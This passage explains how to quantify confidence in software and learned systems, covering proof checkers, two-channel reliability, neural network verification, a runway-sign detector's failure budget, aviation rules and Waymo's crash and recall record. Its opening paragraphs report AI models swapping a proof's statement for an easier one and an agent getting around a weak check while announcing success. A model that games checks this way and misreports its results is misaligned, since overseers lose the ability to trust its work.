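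Making proofs easier to produce may even weaken the protection that Fonseca and colleagues describe. If one agent writes both the program and its specification, a single misunderstanding can put the same mistake in both. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, describes a related problem in which a model replaces the statement it should prove with an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent.

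AI also puts more strain on the proof checker. Lean (2026) reported in July that a flaw in the kernel, the core that checks every proof, let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. Careful users also run nanoda, a second checker written independently. Nanoda did not have that flaw, but an older version had a different one, and *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a false proof that got past both checkers. In September, Lean's release notes (2026) listed three more ways to prove a contradiction, all found with OpenAI's internal models and since fixed. Nanoda accepted one of the same false proofs for the same reason, so the two checkers did not fail independently. The same month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a faulty string function outside the kernel could lead Lean to accept a nonsensical proof.

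How much a proof checker's bugs matter depends on who writes the proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), whose author tests such tools, expresses doubt that the bugs are so dangerous. That seems right for honest human users, since triggering Lean's three flaws required deliberately constructed input. But an AI agent that searches for anything the checker will accept may find such input without anyone intending it. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports that an agent got around a weak check and announced success.

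### How sure to be that a program has no flaw

An assessor should therefore treat a proof as strong but not conclusive evidence that a program is fault-free, and can express the remaining doubt as a probability.

One way is to list the doubts and add them up. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that the specification omits something critical at 0.5%, the chance of a serious flaw in the connecting code at 0.4%, and the chance that the compiler or prover hid a mistake at 0.1%. The chance of a flaw is then at most 1%. These numbers are invented, and the studies above suggest that 0.4% is too low for the connecting code. The probability has to cover everything that can make the system fail. Verdi as a whole had at least eight bugs, although its proved protocol may well have been fault-free.

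Records of earlier projects can help engineers estimate how many mistakes remain in software. Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, treat each stage of development as a barrier that catches a fraction of the mistakes that reach it. In one safety-critical project of about 1,500 lines, they estimated that design and code reviews caught at most about 30% of mistakes, compared with published figures of 70% to 90% for code reviews. Automatic analysis caught at most 77% and testing at most 48%.

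Suppose the programmers had made 15 mistakes. The number left after these three barriers would be

15 × 0.70 × 0.23 × 0.52 ≈ 1.3.

If mistakes occur independently, the chance that none is left is e^(−1.3), or about 27%. With barriers that caught 80%, 80% and 75%, about 0.15 mistakes would remain on average, and the chance that none is left would be about 86%.

Bloomfield and Guerra also use a formula that converts the number of remaining faults, N, into an upper bound on the failure rate. A fault that causes failures at rate λ has probability e^(−λT) of causing none in T hours. If developers repair each fault when it first causes a failure, its expected contribution to the failure rate after T hours is λe^(−λT). This has a maximum of 1/(eT), when λ = 1/T, so N faults together contribute at most N/(eT). For 1.3 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the bound is about 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour.

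Successful tests do much to raise the probability that software is fault-free only if they would probably have revealed a flaw. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a flaw. If the flaw would cause one failure in 1,000 demands, 3,000 successful tests reduce that chance to about 0.55%. If it would cause one failure in a million, the chance stays at almost 10%.

### A tested channel backed by a possibly perfect one

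Littlewood and Rushby found a way to use such a probability in a safety calculation. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is perfect, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and its engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no flaws.

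Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let p(A) be the probability that A fails on a demand, and p(B) the probability that B has any flaw that could make it fail. The plant is in danger only if A fails and B fails too, which requires B to have a flaw. To be cautious, assume that a flawed B fails every time A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B has a flaw) = p(A) × p(B).

Multiplying p(A) by p(B) is legitimate here because B either has a flaw or doesn't, whatever the current demand is. If the assessor knows both probabilities, learning that A has just failed gives no further information about whether B is flawed. Multiplying would not be legitimate for two channels that each fail now and then, since those tend to fail on the same difficult demands.

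If channel A has a 10⁻³ probability of failing on a demand, and channel B has a 10⁻² probability of being imperfect, both fail on at most 10⁻⁵ of demands, or one in 100,000. Testers can establish the figure for A with a few thousand trials. The figure for B requires only 99% confidence that the channel is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for thoroughly analysed software. If testing or analysis of the finished channel B reveals a flaw, the claim of perfection no longer holds and engineers have to replace the channel.

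In practice assessors don't know the two probabilities exactly, and one mistake can affect both. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a safety requirement, the developers of B may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that such a shared mistake makes both channels fail for certain:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p(A) × p(B).

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors use for shared failures. The result is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making B ten times less likely to have a flaw would lower the result only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because C's 10⁻⁵ would remain.

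*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, addresses the same uncertainty. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the paper's rule as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If assessors are 95% confident that p(A) is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p(B) is, they can be 85% confident that the product is below 10⁻⁸. This bound is much lower than 2 × 10⁻⁵, but it has a 15% chance of being wrong.

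A 2005 incident is an example of a shared mistake. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier had control. It calculated the right commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. A separate device also measured the fuel, but the warning computer did not act on that device's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

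Littlewood and Rushby blame the requirements, which were wrong about what made a fuel computer healthy. A backup proved to meet the same requirements would have had the same flaw. They recommend that a backup check something closer to the actual danger, such as whether each tank holds enough fuel.

### What people can prove about a neural network

A frozen neural network is a fixed formula, so engineers can prove things about it too. In a common design, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Take a tiny network with inputs x and y, two neurons and one output:

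h₁ = max(0, 2x − y), h₂ = max(0, x + y), output = h₁ − h₂ + 0.4.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output is positive whenever x is between 0.9 and 1.1 and y is between 0.4 and 0.6. A quick method computes the range of each neuron separately. The first lies between 1.2 and 1.8 and the second between 1.3 and 1.7, so the output lies between −0.1 and 0.9. This range is too wide to prove the property, because the method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x and y. An exact method uses the fact that both neurons' sums are always positive here, so the output is x − 2y + 0.4. Its lowest value is 0.1, which proves the property.

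Exact methods can require a lot of computation because every neuron whose sum could be positive or negative splits the problem into two cases. With 300 such neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, though good solvers can rule out most of them in groups. In 2017 Katz and colleagues at Stanford University used a solver called Reluplex to check 45 networks of 300 neurons each, designed to help drones avoid collisions. One property they checked was that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved such properties over whole ranges of distance, angle and speed, although some checks ran out of time.

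Those networks had only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, and engineers had trained them to imitate an existing table of correct advice. For image classifiers, which can have many thousands of neurons, the usual property to prove is local robustness, which means that the answer stays the same if no pixel of a particular image changes by more than a small amount. A proof that allows changes of up to two brightness levels in a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels covers about 10⁵⁴⁸ images. But there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of that size, and a photograph of a new object, or of the same object from another angle, will usually lie outside the proved region.

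Engineers can get a statistical version of this guarantee for larger networks by adding random noise to many copies of an image and taking the network's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a fraction p of the copies produce that answer, no alteration to the image smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this limit is about 1.16, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical colour image, that is a change of 0.003 in each, less than one brightness level out of 255.

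A proof that a network is robust doesn't show that its answers are right. If a network mistakes a lorry for a bridge, an engineer may be able to prove that it will make the same mistake for every slightly altered version of the picture. To prove that it always recognises lorries, an engineer would first need a definition, in terms of pixels, of which images show a lorry. Developers train networks for this task because nobody can write that definition. Nobody can write one for a language model's truthful or harmless answers either. Retraining also changes the formula, so each new version needs a new proof.

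Engineers can prove properties of a simple channel running alongside the network more easily than properties of the network itself. Littlewood and Rushby's formula allows channel A to be a learned system, as long as testers have measured its failure rate, p(A), under the conditions it will meet. In a novel condition, p(A) could be close to 1. If p(B) is 10⁻², the formula would then limit the failure probability only to about one in 100, and only if a simple program can recognise the danger from its own sensors.

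## A neural network that reads runway signs: giving a learned component a failure probability

Before engineers can put a learned system into a formula like Littlewood and Rushby's, they need a limit on how often it may fail and a way to measure how often it does. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives such a limit for a neural network that helps pilots avoid wrong turns on the ground. Pai starts with the risk budget for the whole system and works down to the share of camera images that the network may misread.

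The network detects "No Entry" signs, which mark places where a taxiing aircraft must not go, such as the wrong end of a one-way taxiway. A camera films the scene ahead, and the network decides whether each image shows a sign. A simple rule then combines the answers and alerts the crew. The complete system can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the alert.

### From a flight hour to a single image

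Pilots should see the signs for themselves, and the alert is extra protection in case something distracts them. The safety assessment therefore classes a faulty alert as a minor failure condition, which has a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree divides this limit among the possible causes and allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for signs that the network misses. An average flight passes two of the signs, so the limit per sign is half that, 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one miss in 5,000 signs.

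The "minor" classification depends on an assumption about pilots, as did the classification Boeing chose for MCAS. The alert is meant for when the crew has overlooked a sign, and the assumption has already failed by then.

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15 metres per second, and the network must be able to detect a sign from up to 85 metres away. The pilot takes three seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers 46 metres, and braking takes another 20 metres. That leaves 19 metres for spotting the sign, which the aircraft covers in about 1.2 seconds. In that time the system examines 12 images, roughly ten a second. It confirms a sign if the network finds one in at least six of the 12 images, which need not be consecutive, so it misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more.

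If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives the probability that the system misses the sign:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed from i = 7 to i = 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images the network misses. If p is 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the whole sum is about 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. That is one sign in 20,000, a quarter of what the budget allows. The sum reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which leaves a margin.

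The result is sensitive to the choice of numbers. Pai adapted a 2024 assessment of the same system in which Dmitriev and colleagues required only five detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19. By the binomial formula, the system would then miss about one sign in 2,500, twice the limit.

### Where the chance comes from

The network is a frozen model and gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so each of its mistakes is a systematic failure. Pai turns these mistakes into a probability by averaging over the images that the camera is likely to record:

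P(wrong answer) = Σ w(x) × P(x), summed over all possible images x.

Here P(x) is the probability that image x appears in use, and w(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The only randomness is in which image appears. Butler and Finelli used the same idea for ordinary programs.

Machine-learning researchers call this average the generalisation error, the expected error on new inputs from the same source as the training examples. They normally use it to judge how good a model is. Pai proves that for a yes-or-no task in which every mistake counts equally, the generalisation error equals the failure probability. An engineer can therefore put a figure that the developers already measure into a fault tree.

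Nobody can calculate the true figure, because nobody can list all the images, so testers have to estimate it from a sample. A result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the estimate is likely to be off. With n independent test images,

P(true and measured rates differ by more than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The true miss rate may be at most 0.124 and the measured rate at most 0.1. Pai takes half the difference, 0.012, as the largest acceptable error ε, and accepts one chance in 1,000 of exceeding it. The testers then need ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²), or about 26,400 images, which is manageable because the rate they are measuring is large.

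### Twelve pictures of the same sign

The calculation assumes that the camera works and is properly calibrated, that nothing corrupts the images on the way to the network, and that no other object nearby looks like a "No Entry" sign. Pai also leaves out false alarms, and concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic. The two most important assumptions are that the test images resemble the images the network receives in use, and that misses in different images are independent.

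Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network misses 5% of images in dry weather and 30% in the rain. If it rains on one approach in five, the average miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, which meets the requirement. At a rainier airport, where it rains on three approaches in five, the same network misses 20% of images. By the binomial formula, the system would miss about one sign in 260, nearly 20 times the limit. Doubling the image miss rate multiplies the sign miss rate by almost 80, because the system fails only when seven misses coincide.

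The formula underestimates the chance of missing a sign, even at the first airport. Rain doesn't start and stop between images a tenth of a second apart, so in a wet approach all 12 images have the 30% miss rate. The chance of seven or more misses is then 3.9%. One approach in five is wet, so the system misses about one sign in 130, though the average miss rate per image is still 10%.

How the misses are spread therefore matters more than how many there are:

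| Where the misses fall | Images missed | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, in any image | 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 5% of dry and 30% of wet images, with one approach in five wet | 10% | 1 in 130 |
| In every image of one sign in ten, and nowhere else | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| Only in the first, most distant image of each approach | 8.3% | None |

The last row shows that dependence between images can also be harmless. A network that reliably fails at long range but reliably succeeds closer up will always make its six detections.

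The third row is extreme, but much rarer unfamiliar signs would still put the system over the limit. Suppose that one sign in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the training data, perhaps repainted in a non-standard style, and that the network misses it in all 12 images. If misses were independent at 10% each, this would happen only once in a trillion signs. With these unfamiliar signs, the system misses about 1.05 × 10⁻³ of all signs, more than five times the limit.

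A test of average accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the unfamiliar signs raise the miss rate per image only from 10% to 10.09%, and the test allows an error of 1.2 percentage points. Testers would have to count missed signs instead. By the 3/p rule, they would need about 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign to show with 95% confidence that the system misses no more than one sign in 5,000. Grouping their 26,400 images into sets of 12 would give them only 2,200 approaches, and these would not all be independent if the same signs reappeared in the same light.

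Pai acknowledges that successive images from a video are not independent, but responds that the formula only sets the requirements, and that testers must then check the network against them using realistic, dependent images. This defence is reasonable because one of the requirements is the limit per sign, which a network that misses one sign in 130 would fail. Pai also argues that any network that meets the requirements will meet the safety objective, but this is true only if testers check the limit per sign directly. The limit per image is a useful target for developers, but meeting it is weak evidence of safety.

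Relying on the formula would be more dangerous for a more critical function. If a network missed one image in 50, the formula would predict that it missed fewer than one sign in a billion. Testers could confirm the first figure with a few thousand images, but the second would come almost entirely from the assumption of independence. Engineers make the same mistake when they multiply the failure probabilities of similar programs.

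### Why the network gets a number and ordinary software doesn't

Pai's fault tree includes hardware failures and the network's missed detections. Following normal aviation practice, it leaves out errors in the conventional software that counts the detections and issues the alert. The network and this software are both deterministic, but of the two, only the network is given a failure probability, which Pai describes as a departure from convention.

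European regulators are taking a similar approach. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from March 2024, confirms that the reliability of conventional software is "not quantified per se". For a learned component, however, EASA asks developers to choose performance measurements that yield an empirical probability for each safety-relevant failure mode. These probabilities supplement development assurance and do not replace it.

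This reversal can be justified because the sign-reading network will misread some images even if its developers do everything right, whereas engineers release a conventional program believing that no serious error remains. In the sum for a system that may contain a flaw, the network's P(flaw present) is therefore 1, and the estimate depends entirely on how often the flaw causes a failure. Leaving out that number would exclude an expected failure from the analysis.

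The regulators' old objection that no method gives trustworthy figures is also weaker here, because testers can measure a miss rate of 10% and, with more effort, a rate of one missed sign in 5,000.

Some of the usual evidence, such as tests that run every statement in a program, is also weaker for a network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve full coverage. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would have to satisfy the new rules.

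They report that the FAA also wants more attention to the finished model. It has asked applicants to state the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside its operating domain. The agency is concerned that the industry's draft standard concentrates on how developers build a model rather than how well it works, although the FAA itself concentrates on the development process for conventional software.

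The committee writing that standard has described deployed models in more traditional terms. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two standards bodies involved, a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The same presentation defines safety in machine learning in terms of performance at thresholds and acceptance of errors. These positions are compatible if "correct" means the model meets its threshold. But then a correct model may misread the same sign every day, which is not what engineers mean when they call a conventional program correct.

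### EASA's proposals and the unfinished standard

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general requirements for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA's plan for this rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the work on the 2024 concept paper. Public comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

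The proposals deal with the weak points in Pai's calculation mostly by restricting what developers may do. EASA says in comments quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it will not allow a certified system to keep learning in operation. Developers must retrain the model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change process. The agency will also initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be. The 2024 concept paper excludes learned components that would need assurance level A or B, which rules out functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. At least for now, nobody may therefore use a binomial formula to claim one failure in a billion for a learned component on an airliner.

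To make the test images resemble those the system will receive in use, developers must define the operating domain and show that the training and test data represent it. For the sign reader, the domain might cover taxi speed, lighting, weather, camera position and current sign designs. Developers must also analyse what happens when the system receives inputs from outside the domain, and reduce the effects.

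Defining the domain is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method because EASA gives developers no further guidance. A list of conditions can include only what its writers thought of. If they did not think of repainted signs, a repainted sign in good weather falls inside the stated domain, and a monitor that checks speed, light and rain will not reject it.

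EASA wants developers to calculate bounds on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs. Hoeffding's inequality gives one such bound, but only for inputs drawn from the same source as the test data. Testing on more images from that source makes the estimate more precise, but it still doesn't apply to an airport whose signs look different.

EASA therefore also requires monitoring in service. Developers have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists drift in the data among the topics authorities should ask about. Monitoring could work well for a minor function like the sign alert. At the limit Pai sets, the system would miss about 290 signs a year across a fleet making 2,000 flights a day, enough to reveal a pattern. A pilot who has already seen the sign may not notice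 that no alert came, but an operator could find the misses by comparing the recorded detections with a map of the airport's signs.

In June 2026 the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts (EASA, 2026). It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent. Pai's argument for classing a missed sign as minor would not hold in that case, because it depends on a pilot who is also looking out of the window.

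The industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, is still unfinished. Its first version covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to assurance level C. An early ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

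American developers have not had to wait for it. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins agreed with the FAA on a way to show that a small neural network complies with existing rules. The network, which is at assurance level D, recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. Testers can presumably use the old algorithm to get a reference answer for any input they choose. A sign reader has no such reference, so people have to label its test images.

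### Unfixed or only unknown

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which still does. The sign reader is learned AI. Its behaviour is fixed because its parameters, which will not change in use, determine its answer to every possible image. Engineers don't know most of those answers, but they can find any one by running the network on the image.

Developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on the smaller ones on the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between the two kinds of computer can subtly alter the model's behaviour. Tests of the original model are good evidence only if the developer shows that the converted version gives equivalent answers.

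The distinction matters because testing can permanently reduce ignorance about a fixed network. If engineers run the network on photographs of 1,000 snow-covered signs, they learn how this version handles those images, and the result stays valid until someone retrains the network. If the network kept learning in use, the result could be out of date within a day.

The network's failure probability, by contrast, is not fixed, because P(x) changes when an airline adds a destination or an airport replaces its signs. Pai accepts that the miss rate is constant only while the mix of inputs is stable, and recommends considering how long that is likely to last. A pump's failure rate also changes if an operator moves the pump somewhere hotter, but engineers know in advance that heat affects pumps. They may not know which change in a sign's appearance affects a network until it starts missing signs.

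Some images also have no agreed right answer, such as when snow hides all but a corner of a sign, or a lorry drives past carrying a new one. The sum that defines the failure probability requires a right answer for every image, so the network's response to these images can't be counted as a success or a failure until somebody decides whether it should report the signs. For "No Entry" signs, engineers can settle most such cases by looking at the image and agreeing on a label.

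## Driverless cars: flaws found on the road after release

The runway-sign network backs up a pilot who is also watching the taxiway. A driverless taxi relies on similar networks with nobody at the wheel, and thousands of taxis run the same software. Their operators collect far more evidence than any test programme could, but they collect it after release, when any flaw the tests missed is already in every car.

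### Harm when nothing has broken

Carmakers use ISO 26262, a version of IEC 61508 for cars, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011. It covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver or others could avoid that harm. The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D. Loss of braking on all four wheels gets D, the strictest, while a failed tail light typically gets A. Harm is rated much harder to avoid in a driverless taxi, because there is no driver to brake or steer.

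ISO 26262 treats design flaws much as IEC 61508 does. It sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D, and relies on rigorous development to prevent systematic failures.

Driver-assistance systems exposed a gap in this scheme. Suppose an automatic braking system mistakes a white lorry for part of a bright sky. The camera and computer work, and the program runs as designed, but the car doesn't brake. Since nothing has malfunctioned, the case falls outside ISO 26262. ISO therefore wrote a second standard, ISO 21448, which it published in full in 2022. It covers harm from incomplete specifications, from sensors and algorithms that are not good enough for the situation, and from misuse the maker could have foreseen.

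ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

| Scenario | Example | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Known and safe | Stopping at a red light on a dry road | Check that it stays safe when the software changes |
| Known and unsafe | Spray from a lorry that blinds a sensor | Improve the design, or keep the car out of those conditions |
| Unknown and unsafe | A road layout nobody thought of, which the car handles badly | Search for such cases by driving, simulation and monitoring |
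| Unknown and safe | A road layout nobody thought of, which the car handles well | Nothing, unless testing happens to reveal it |

The aim is to shrink the two unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can't list the unknown scenarios, but they can estimate how much harm these cause. They choose an acceptable rate of harm and work out how far the cars must drive to show they meet it. ISO 21448 thus includes in the calculation some of the design flaws that ISO 26262 leaves out.

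### How far a car must drive to show that it is safe

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated these distances in *Driving to Safety*. They used the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

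Showing that the cars are better takes longer. Suppose their true rate is 20% lower, or 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile. The difference from human drivers is then 2.18 × 10⁻⁹, and for 95% confidence it has to be at least 1.645 times the standard error, which measures how much the estimate varies by chance. The distance needed is

n = 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ × (1.645 / (2.18 × 10⁻⁹))² ≈ 4.97 × 10⁹ miles.

The same hundred cars would need about 227 years of driving, and around 43 people would die during that testing. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

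That conclusion still holds for a test fleet, but one company's cars have since carried paying passengers almost as far as the first of these distances.

### What Waymo's crash record covers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The human figures come from police reports and state mileage records for passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, and counts every crash that involves one of its moving cars, regardless of fault.

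The table shows what average human drivers would have experienced over the same distance. The death figures use the same 2013 national rate as Kalra and Paddock.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% |
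| Death | 0.011 | 3 | Not reported separately | Unknown |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo calculates its intervals with a Poisson method, which assumes that crashes happen independently. By this method, 183 crashes imply a reduction of about 79% to 85%. There were only three serious crashes, but that is so far below 58 that the interval is still only about 85% to 99%. These intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human benchmark as exact.

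The record can't yet support a claim about deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as average drivers would have about a 5.2% chance of covering 271.3 million miles without a death, so even if no one had died in these crashes, the result would have fallen just short of 95% confidence. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

The benchmark has other weaknesses. Many human crashes go unreported, and Waymo corrects for this in the injury figures but not in those for airbags or serious injuries. The missing correction probably makes Waymo's cars look slightly worse than they are. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. None of the cities gets much snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving in snow.

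The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). From crash reports for 2021 to 2024, it counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Allowing for chance variation in the number of crashes, the same Poisson method gives a reduction of between about 59% and 75%. Injury crashes were reduced by 81%, close to Waymo's figure.

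Results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also warns that the federal reporting system can't keep track of a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

### One flaw in every car

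A fleet can have a low average crash rate even though every car in it has the same dangerous flaw. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. A badly made part may affect only some of the recalled cars, but in its reports on software defects, Waymo put the share of recalled cars with the defect at 100%.

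One such flaw concerned school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. Waymo had also designed its cars not to get in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, these two aims came into conflict after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

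All 3,067 of Waymo's cars had the flaw. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident was on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October and updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The cars received 12 citations but hit nobody.

The feature that gives way to buses was older than the release and had not caused this behaviour before. Engineers who tested only the new prediction method might have found that it predicted well, because the danger came from how another part of the software used its predictions.

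The problem continued after the update. The NTSB is investigating incidents with school buses in Austin, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy was adequate, since most of the violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had made further improvements and had received no citations since March.

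Another flaw appeared on freeways. On 11 April 2026 one Waymo car drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix and into a construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

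By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. Eight did so between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo tightened its operating limits, and three more did so on 9 November, according to a summary of the filing in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, from the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. On 11 November California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a new recall covered all 4,488 driverless vehicles. Waymo was still working on the remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

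Along with the recall for closed lanes, Waymo filed a second recall after a collision in May. A car had stopped at a police officer's signal, but passing traffic then hid the officer from view. When the traffic cleared, the car set off without permission and hit another vehicle. The car had recognised the signal but had not kept obeying it while the officer was out of sight.

Another flaw was that, on faster roads, the cars might slow down for deep water but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 cars, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The first incident was on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Waymo restricted driving in bad weather the same day. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were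 entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

IEC 61508 left systematic failures out of its calculations on the grounds that a change could fix them permanently. Waymo made changes to address problems with school buses, construction zones and floods, but similar events followed in each case. Some of the later events may have had different causes, and NHTSA has not finished its inquiry. Even so, "drives into closed lanes" describes a very large group of scenarios, and an update can fix the ones engineers have seen but miss others that look much the same to a person.

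Waymo's average crash rate already includes any harm these flaws did on ordinary streets. The company reported no collisions from the original school-bus flaw or from the closed-lane events in the autumn, and its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. Taking the whole fleet off the road would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented. But the average can't settle whether the cars should have been on freeways, because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. It is also slow to reveal a flaw like the one with school buses, because most cars that pass a stopped bus hit nobody, and a fleet could do it many times before a child was hurt. Counting violations would give a much earlier warning.

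### Why the events come in clusters

Waymo cars run the same software, so when one misreads a line of cones, the next to arrive sees nearly the same scene and can make the same mistake, whereas a human driver usually makes it alone. That is why the 13 entries in the construction-zone report fall on only three dates, with one, five and seven cars.

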